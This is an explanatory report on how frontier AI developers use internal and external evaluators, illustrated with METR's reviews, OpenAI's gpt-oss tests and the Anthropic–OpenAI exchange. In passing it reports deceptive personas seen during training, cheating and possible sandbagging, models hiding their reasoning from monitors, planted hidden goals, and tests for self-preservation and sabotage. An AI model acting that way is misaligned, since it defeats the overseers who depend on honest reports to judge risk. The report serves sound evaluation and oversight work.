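# Internal and External Auditors for Frontier AI Evaluations: How to Choose Them and What Qualifies Them

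## Who evaluates and audits frontier AI models?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Before a developer releases a model, someone has to test what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards against misuse or harm work. Developers do much of this testing themselves, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Non-profit laboratories, consulting firms, government institutes and occasionally a competitor do the rest.

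An evaluation is a test or structured study of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An audit checks a developer's claims, or the practices it has promised to follow, against a stated criterion. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Evaluations can supply part of the evidence for an audit, but an auditor can also do useful work without testing the model.

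In May 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent non-profit, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, which is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. The review covered the section on automated research and development, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

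An internal evaluator works for the developer whose model is being tested. An external evaluator is a person or organisation that the developer neither employs nor owns. External evaluators are not necessarily independent, because they can still have money or friendships at stake. Developers use both kinds because each has a weakness. Company staff know the systems well, but readers have reason to discount what a company says about its own product. Outsiders may be free of that conflict, but Brundage and colleagues note that they often lack the access needed to judge the risk.

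### One evaluation, from question to release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with open weights, which anyone can download and train further. The main safety question was whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model, or continue its training on material they chose, until it reached "High" capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack. Tests of the model as OpenAI had built it could not settle that question. "High" is a danger threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

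*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI's staff played the attacker, trained a worst-case version of the model, and had outsiders review the method while it could still change. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to repeat the training, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure or expertise for it. Over several weeks, it sent them records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. METR was one of the reviewers, and its *Updates*, a running list of its publications, includes a summary of what it recommended and how OpenAI followed up. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. The final decision remained with OpenAI, which judged that even the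 maliciously trained version stayed below High and published the weights.

OpenAI calls this a methodology review, and uses it where outsiders cannot practically run the tests themselves. More often, outsiders can test the model directly. For GPT-5, also released in 2025, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it both with and without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance. In a lighter form of outside help, OpenAI has subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field. One panel wrote biological scenarios, worked through them with a version of GPT-5 that refuses nothing, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice.

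Developers test a model, fix what they find, test again and then decide about release, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, divides the developer's testing into two stages. Internal teams assess first the model's capabilities and then the mitigations, and third parties can confirm or supplement either assessment. If the tests reveal a dangerous skill, the developer may train the model to decline certain requests from the public. If they reveal bad behaviour, the developer may disclose it or postpone the release. Results usually appear in a "system card", a report that companies often publish alongside a new model, but with little detail on how they were obtained.

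External evaluators tend to join the cycle of testing and fixing near its end. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release in 2026. NPR reports that SecureBio got four days and narrowed its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. If evaluators find a problem on the last of four days, there is little time to fix it and retest unless the developer is willing to delay the release.

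### The range of arrangements

The developer's own evaluation team works most closely with the model. Kumari reports, for example, that specialist teams at Google DeepMind manually attack the Gemini models in addition to running automated safety tests. Such teams can work throughout development and change safety measures during training.

An internal audit function is part of the company, but it checks the work of other units and reports to the board, so that the people who built or tested a model are not also the ones who vouch for the process. Banks have had such units for decades, but they are rare among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, found internal audit "almost entirely absent". The nearest example is G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, which commits to independent internal audits of compliance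 with its own policy. The review scored this commitment at only 25 per cent, because checking whether staff follow a policy differs from checking whether the controls work.

The most familiar commercial evaluators outside the company are paid contractors. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, evaluates Anthropic's models, and Anthropic funds the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The non-profit METR, by contrast, accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, NPR reports, although it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. METR gets its money from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

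Rival developers can also evaluate each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own behavioural tests on the other's models. Governments have set up institutes to test models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' pre-release testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The pilots so far vary in how closely they match this description. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which six people from Apollo, a group that studies whether models scheme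 against their developers, are to spend four months within OpenAI.

These labels overlap. Faculty is both a paid contractor and an embedded evaluator, and METR is a non-profit that also has staff inside Anthropic. Calling an evaluator "internal" or "external" therefore leaves out much that readers of its reports would want to know.

### Four questions behind two words

The words "internal" and "external" conflate four separate questions: who does the work, who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and who controls what is made public. When a developer uses its own evaluation team, the answer to all four is the developer. When an external evaluator does the work, the developer may still choose the evaluator, pay for the evaluation, or control what is made public.

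METR's evaluation of GPT-5 was carried out and funded from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the evaluator and had the final say on publication. METR's staff did the work, using METR's own measure of how long a task a model can complete. OpenAI chose METR in the sense that nobody could test the unreleased model without an invitation. OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, never contingent on the result, and that some decline it. METR accepts none. Under the contract terms that OpenAI has made public, assessors must submit their work for written approval before they publish it, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential information. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidentiality and check facts, and METR's report was published.

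Evaluators chosen by the same developer can have different publication rights. In October 2026, Anthropic was working with two non-profits it had chosen, SecureBio and METR, and only SecureBio needed approval to publish. Anthropic could require narrowly defined redactions of confidential passages from METR but could not veto its findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Developers have a real interest in controlling publication, since the same facts can be both valuable trade secrets and evidence about risk. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

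A developer can also choose the individual evaluators, as well as the organisation they work for. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many of its November 2026 agreements, OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and can decide which OpenAI staff they may speak to. A developer that announces an "external evaluation" may therefore have answered only the first of the four questions.

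### How practice developed

Outside testing of frontier models began on a small scale. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Some observers concluded that the models had passed an audit and that an outside body was now watching the companies. METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and described the work as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve.

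METR's reasons for not calling its work an audit are still a fair test of whether an evaluation is one. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to deploy. The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never saw the final version, which had a longer context length and solved problems better than the versions they tested.

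Outside evaluation was no more common in 2024 than the year before. A blogger who reviewed the companies' public statements that year at first found only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access before deployment, in which Google DeepMind shared a model with the UK institute to a minimal extent. A correction later added several outside groups that had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro over a number of weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off. METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. The companies had done plenty of "red-teaming" with outsiders, but the blogger did not count it. According to the post, red-teaming involves several people with relevant expertise each spending about ten hours trying to get something dangerous out of a model, whereas a serious evaluator brings test suites that took something like 10,000 hours to develop.

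People in the field disagreed about what limited third-party audits. An Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party then able to perform a full audit, so demanding one meant demanding something that did not exist. Someone from METR replied that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. Both could be right, and each shortage makes the other worse. Evaluators without access have little chance to build skill, and developers have little reason to give access to evaluators who lack it.

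The deadlock over outside testing eased in 2025. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. Outside evaluators also began to review what developers write about their models, in addition to the models themselves. METR listed five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, including the critical review from May 2026.

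As of November 2026, outside groups regularly test leading models before release, and some have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They still work largely under voluntary agreements, in which the developer chooses the evaluator and negotiates what the evaluator may see.

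## What can internal and external evaluators each find?

In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged AI developers' internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones. NTIA had asked companies, researchers and campaign groups how to hold developers to account, and it based this judgment on comments from four trade associations and the software company Workday. These commenters had an interest in the matter, since evaluators would be examining them or their members, but outside evaluators did lack agreed standards at the time. NTIA still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, and *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommended using both kinds of evaluation.

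NTIA was writing about all kinds of AI systems and had few frontier cases to draw on. External evaluators have since done enough work on frontier models to partly test the usual arguments for internal and external evaluation.

### What insiders see

Internal evaluators can observe a model during training. Anthropic's staff, for example, saw a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked what the staff had observed and how they had dealt with it. METR knew to ask because Anthropic had mentioned the persona in internal documents or in answers to earlier questions. Someone who tests only the finished model is unlikely to learn about behaviour that training has since removed or hidden.

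Employees also work with models that nobody outside the company has. In 2026 Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). Employees can also start without a contract, while external evaluators may have little time. SecureBio, for example, had to fit its work on GPT-6 Astra into four days.

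Internal evaluators also benefit from secrecy. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. This argument suits BSA's members, but it is plausible, because people write more freely about a fault when only colleagues will read about it. The drawback is that much of what internal evaluators find will stay inside the company. The Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, proposed that developers who cannot securely give outsiders enough access should at least publish which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found one.

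People who know a system well can still miss its faults. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. Nobody at the company had noticed it earlier, according to a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. No outsider forced the company to report the gap. Both the delay in finding it and the decision to disclose it differ from the usual picture of internal evaluators as people who find everything and disclose little.

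### What outsiders add

The simplest argument for external evaluators is that they gain nothing from a release. The engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest". External evaluators may have other ties to the developer, such as being paid by it, but they do not usually depend on the product's success. Even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum sees a role for third parties.

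Outsiders may also notice different things. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) pointed to some mildly misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed. METR inferred that similar behaviour might remain undetected. A METR employee who spent three weeks inside a developer found weaknesses in its monitoring that the developer had not known about.

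An outsider can also compare companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An employee of one of the four could hardly have done this, since the other three would have had to open their internal systems to a competitor. Specialist knowledge is another reason to use outside evaluators. OpenAI, for example, had outside subject experts write biological scenarios for GPT-5.

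External evaluators, however, must take some facts on trust. When METR tested GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but also helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. To check whether these results could be misleading, for instance because of how OpenAI had trained the model, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers raised METR's confidence, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's independent analysis therefore relied partly on information from OpenAI.

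For some risks, trust of this kind may not be enough. METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, left out most forms of "lab sabotage", in which a model undermines the company that runs it. METR wrote that a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the developer.

### From finding a danger to making it known

People outside the company learn of a danger only if an evaluator finds it and reports it, so the chance that they learn of it is the chance that the evaluator finds it multiplied by the chance that the evaluator reports what it finds. The numbers below are invented.

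Suppose a model has one real danger. Internal evaluators know the system well, so they have a 0.8 chance of finding it, but only a 0.6 chance of getting the news out of the company if they do. The chance that the danger becomes known outside the company is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. External evaluators have less access, so they have only a 0.5 chance of finding it, but a 0.95 chance of reporting it if they do, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The two results are almost the same, although internal evaluators are less likely to report a danger they find and external evaluators are less likely to find it.

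If both groups test the model, the danger stays hidden only if both fail to reveal it. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.52 × 0.525 = 0.273, so the chance that the danger becomes known is about 0.73. That is about 50% higher than with the first evaluator alone, even though the second is no better than the first.

This gain shrinks if the two groups tend to miss the same things. An outsider who reads the developer's transcripts will not see a danger that the developer's prompts never brought out, and one who runs the developer's test suite will miss what the suite misses. In the extreme case, outsiders find only dangers that the insiders also find. There is then a 0.5 chance that both groups find the danger, in which case it almost always becomes known, and a 0.3 chance that only the insiders find it, in which case it becomes known only if they report it. The total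 chance that the danger becomes known falls to 0.67.

The gain also shrinks if the developer controls what outsiders publish. Suppose the developer now makes a single decision about whether anyone can report the danger, with a 0.6 chance of allowing it. Different methods still help, because they give a 0.9 chance that at least one group finds the danger, but the chance that it becomes known is only 0.54. If the outsiders also find nothing that the insiders missed, that chance is 0.48, the same as without them.

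| Chance that the danger becomes known (invented numbers) | Each group reports on its own | The developer decides for both |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' misses are independent | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Outsiders find only what insiders also find | 0.67 | 0.48 |

On these figures, control over publication does more damage than shared data, but this depends on how candid the developer is. If the developer disclosed nine tenths of what its staff found, shared data would do more damage, giving a chance of 0.77 compared with 0.81 under control over publication. An outsider with its own methods is therefore worth most to a candid developer, while freedom to publish matters most when the developer is not candid. The model leaves out false alarms and treats a danger as either found or missed, although real evaluators often end up with a doubt about someone's argument.

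### A test with a known answer

Nobody can tell from the record of past evaluations how likely evaluators are to find a danger, because the record omits dangers that every evaluator missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In the "auditing game" described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden, misaligned goal, and four independent research teams tried to identify it. Three of the four succeeded, according to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*.

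The teams' methods included interpreting activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text), manipulating prompts and analysing the data used for fine-tuning. Anyone who can use a model can manipulate its prompts, but the other two methods require the model's internals or its training data, which outsiders can get for a closed model only if the developer provides them.

The study is good evidence that people can uncover a model's hidden goal without being told what it is, but weaker evidence about outsiders in general. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and we can't tell from the result whether the model's makers would have done better under the same conditions. The players of an auditing game also know there is something to look for. An evaluator with a few days before a release doesn't know this, and has to decide both where to look and whether finding nothing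 means that nothing is there.

Anthropic has since built AI agents that carry out such audits without human intervention. One investigates a model freely, another runs structured behavioural tests, and a third writes prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Techzine reports that the agents, working together, exposed up to 42 per cent of the hidden characteristics in some cases. They did worst on behaviour that appears only in a particular context. An auditor can therefore miss more than half of the planted characteristics even with the developer's own tools. Outside evaluators using the same agents would probably miss much the same things.

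### Rivals test each other

Another developer's safety team is an external evaluator with skills, tools and computing power comparable to the internal team's. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. They published their results in parallel that August. OpenAI (2025) said it took part because such exchanges keep testing each laboratory's models in new and challenging scenarios.

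Anthropic tested models for flattery of the user, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse and the ability to undermine safety evaluations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) notes that the tests took place in simulated settings with some external safeguards switched off. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

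Both companies had already released the models they exchanged, so the findings could not delay a launch. They could inform the next model, and OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had since launched. The teams tested for tendencies and did not estimate how likely real harm was. According to eWeek, Anthropic's team called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from mature". Two capable teams may therefore both miss a problem that the whole field misses.

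Rival companies also have conflicts of interest when they evaluate each other's models. A company might gain from making its competitor look bad, or from going easy on a competitor that is testing the company's models at the same time. Publishing both sets of results on the same day lets readers compare them, but it does not remove either motive.

### What OpenAI changed in the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI cannot add safeguards to an open-weight model or revoke access to it once people have downloaded it, so before releasing gpt-oss it asked outsiders how to strengthen its own staff's simulated attack on the model. METR (2025) read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same kind of attack on an older model, o4-mini. METR sent back 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

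| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (bringing out the most the model can do) | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's figures add up to eight, probably because METR counted one urgent item as only partly addressed. OpenAI took most of the advice on running its existing tests more rigorously but left out most of the suggested extra tests. It had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which favours small changes.

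Some of the repairs affected central evidence. OpenAI's o3, a model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which measures the ability to spot errors in laboratory procedures, so a model's score there could weigh heavily in deciding whether it counted as High. METR asked for checks on the test's robustness. An earlier version turned out to overestimate what models could do, and OpenAI ran all the models again on a corrected one. Outside review therefore does not always raise estimates of danger. OpenAI also extended the attack with training data in which o3 had planted errors in biology procedures for the model to find.

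METR had less success when it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but could not check how OpenAI got from those measurements to a classification.

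OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and asked for one material cut, a passage comparing the published paper with its earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but the passage covered OpenAI's response on the thresholds, where the two still disagreed.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an external evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times. In four of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. The fifth, from October 2026, was a lighter review that relied solely on Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

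The reviews mattered more than METR's agreement with Anthropic's overall conclusions suggests. In the first, from October 2025, METR questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that a model might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything incriminating in its chain of thought. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime, the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about a redacted passage comparing the models with earlier ones.

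*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with two reviews, one by METR and one by Anthropic's own staff. The reviews were not fully independent, because METR had read a draft of the internal one. Reading the draft helped METR understand the case better, but it may also have led METR to focus on the same parts of the case as the internal reviewers.

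The May 2026 review, in which METR objected to Anthropic's staff survey, shows the value of evidence from outside the company. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that its argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all the research itself. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Two months earlier, METR had also been reassured by Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence but arrives too late to inform a release.

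In November 2026, METR questioned Anthropic's view that its models had not reached an early warning threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. After 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

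Readers can check little of the reasoning behind those figures. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to state its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk that METR was describing. The public learned of a disagreement it would otherwise have missed, but has to take METR's side of it largely on trust.

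### An auditor inside the company

Some failures have little to do with a model's capabilities. A classifier may stop covering everything it is meant to cover, or a warning may never reach the people who decide on a release. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers need a permanent unit to look for such failures. He draws on the "three lines" model from corporate governance. In an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and run the models, the second would be the specialists who help them manage risk, and the third would be internal audit, which checks the other two.

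Schuett argues for internal audit because the risks are hard to manage. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, models can spread quickly, and a developer cannot easily stop a released model from doing harm. Developers also seemed to him not to follow best practice in governing risk. A board that hears about safety only from the executives who want to release the model has no good way to discover such failings. An internal auditor can report to the board without going through those executives, and can examine material that the company would be reluctant to show an outsider.

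He acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its staff's ability to recognise a practice that does not work. This last weakness may be the hardest to overcome, because few people have experience of auditing a frontier developer.

Such a unit does not replace an external evaluator, because its reports go to the board. It may make insiders more likely to find a danger, and it makes the company's directors more likely to hear of one, but it does not directly make anyone else more likely to hear. The directors are responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety, and they can withhold an unwelcome report.

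Schuett wants companies to coordinate internal and external assurance. A later proposal, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), covers what an internal audit unit should examine, how much technical information it needs, how often it should audit, and how to staff it while preserving both security and independence. It leaves open how to divide the work among internal audit, safety teams, external evaluators and the board. Coordination can save effort and close gaps in coverage, but an external evaluator who starts from the internal auditors' findings may miss the same problems they did.

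## Which evaluations suit which evaluators?

How to divide the work between internal and external auditors depends on the evaluation. Running multiple-choice questions on each new version of a model takes little more than computing power and access to the model, but judging whether a company's evidence justifies a release takes expertise and some independence from the company. Six factors matter most in deciding who should run each evaluation.

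Evaluators need enough domain knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. A software engineer, for example, can't easily tell whether a model's laboratory procedure would work. Access to the model also matters. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access they also see part of its inner workings, and with white-box access they can examine its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Secrecy complicates access because developers may want to protect their weights, evaluators their questions, and governments what they know about weapons and the people who want them.

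Frequency matters because a test that has to run on every version of a model needs to be cheap and readily available. Judgement matters because some results need more interpretation than others. It makes little difference who runs a multiple-choice test that a program can mark, but the choice of evaluator matters a great deal when competent people can disagree about whether the results add up to "low risk". Finally, developers benefit more from some results than from others. For example, a score just below a danger threshold may spare a developer months of extra work on safeguards.

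The developer's own staff are usually better suited to evaluations that need internal access or frequent repetition, while outsiders are better suited to those that depend on judgement or in which the developer has a stake in the result. A single evaluation often has all of these features, so it can help to divide the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) separates an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Different people can do each part. For example, a developer can run a test that an outsider has designed and will mark.

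### What practitioners recommend

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, says in its 2025 report that outside assessment complements internal safety work but does not replace it. The Forum describes three jobs that outsiders could do. For confirmation, they check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, examining whether the tests measure what they should, or tracing the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. For robustness, they use their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. For supplementation, they provide knowledge or staff that the developer lacks.

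The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one might need independent methods too. Each way of checking has limits. To repeat a test, evaluators need nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often can't get. A review of methods can reveal a badly designed test but not a mistake in running it. Reviewers of the whole argument rely on documents, which describe how safeguards should work, not how they perform under attack.

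OpenAI also distinguishes three forms of outside help, which fit the Forum's scheme fairly well. In an independent evaluation, outsiders use their own methods to reach their own conclusion, as several groups did for GPT-5 on autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattack. A methodology review, such as the one for gpt-oss, is a kind of confirmation. Expert probing, such as the biology panel's work on GPT-5, is closest to supplementation, because OpenAI adds the experts' scores to its own assessment. A developer that credits "external experts" may mean any of these, but only an independent evaluation produces a conclusion the developer did not write.

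*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the view of an evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, which wrote it before February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The institute asked for a version of the model that refuses nothing, the ability to fine-tune and to switch safeguards on and off, and regular discussions with the developer's own testers, including their results. The Forum would give outsiders "only the minimum information necessary". The two could accept each other's principles and still disagree about most actual requests, because neither principle specifies who decides what is necessary.

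The institute sorts its tests into three tiers to use its time well. Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggest a model is much more capable than earlier ones in a worrying area, the institute moves to standard tests. These add manual work and some attacks by experts, and take another week or two. A large jump in capability or a concerning result then leads to elevated tests, which can include studies with human participants and take several weeks. The institute designs its experiments and drafts the structure of its report before it receives the model, so it can start testing immediately.

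This system saves scarce experts for the models that need them, but if a light test misses a dangerous capability, nobody runs the deeper tests that might have found it. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how well results in one tier predict results in the next. It also thought the science was too immature for any evaluator to certify a model as safe.

### Government or private evaluators

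External auditors can be public or private. Stein and colleagues propose a three-step method for choosing between them. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in areas including aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants.

They first ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the information is sensitive, if checking the company's claims is expensive, if the risks are uncertain, and if people outside the company could suffer serious harm. In the nine regimes, public bodies did more of the auditing where these conditions were stronger. In aviation, they help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

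The second step is to ask who has, or could build, the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently. This matters more when the audit is less critical. The third is to match auditors to each part of the audit. All four conditions apply strongly to a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so a public body should be directly involved. Checking whether a company followed its own release procedure is similar to work that private auditors already do in other industries, so a private firm could do it under public supervision.

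For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend public involvement in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most governance audits, security audits and black-box tests to private evaluators under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. Their comparison describes who audits what but does not measure whether the audits worked, so it cannot show whether close auditing by public bodies is the reason aviation is safe.

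Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger share of the work than governments. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also worry about giving a single institution oversight of AI. Governments would set standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Brundage has a stake in this view. He leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

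The two proposals differ mainly over tests that need deep access to dangerous models. Stein and colleagues have the better case where an evaluator needs classified knowledge, as in parts of biology and cybersecurity. Their case is weaker for deception tests, because classified knowledge helps little there and small non-profits have much of the experience.

### Automated capability tests

Developers are best placed to run automated tests routinely, because they can test each version of a model during training, while outsiders usually test once, near release. Scoring these tests takes little judgement, although somebody has to write good questions and marking rules. The UK institute has subject experts write the rules, uses an AI model to mark the answers, and checks the model's marks against those of human experts. The institute still warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated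 tests alone.

A model that has seen an evaluation's questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested, or can appear safer than it is. An outside evaluator can avoid this by keeping its questions secret, but it normally has to send them to the model through the developer's servers. Evaluators have mostly relied on developers' promises not to log the questions. An evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) links this conflict between protecting the questions and protecting the weights to many developers' reluctance to give evaluators deep access.

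In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a technical solution that let AVERI test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first such test of a proprietary model of this class. The questions came from an unused reserve for AILuminate, a safety test run by MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

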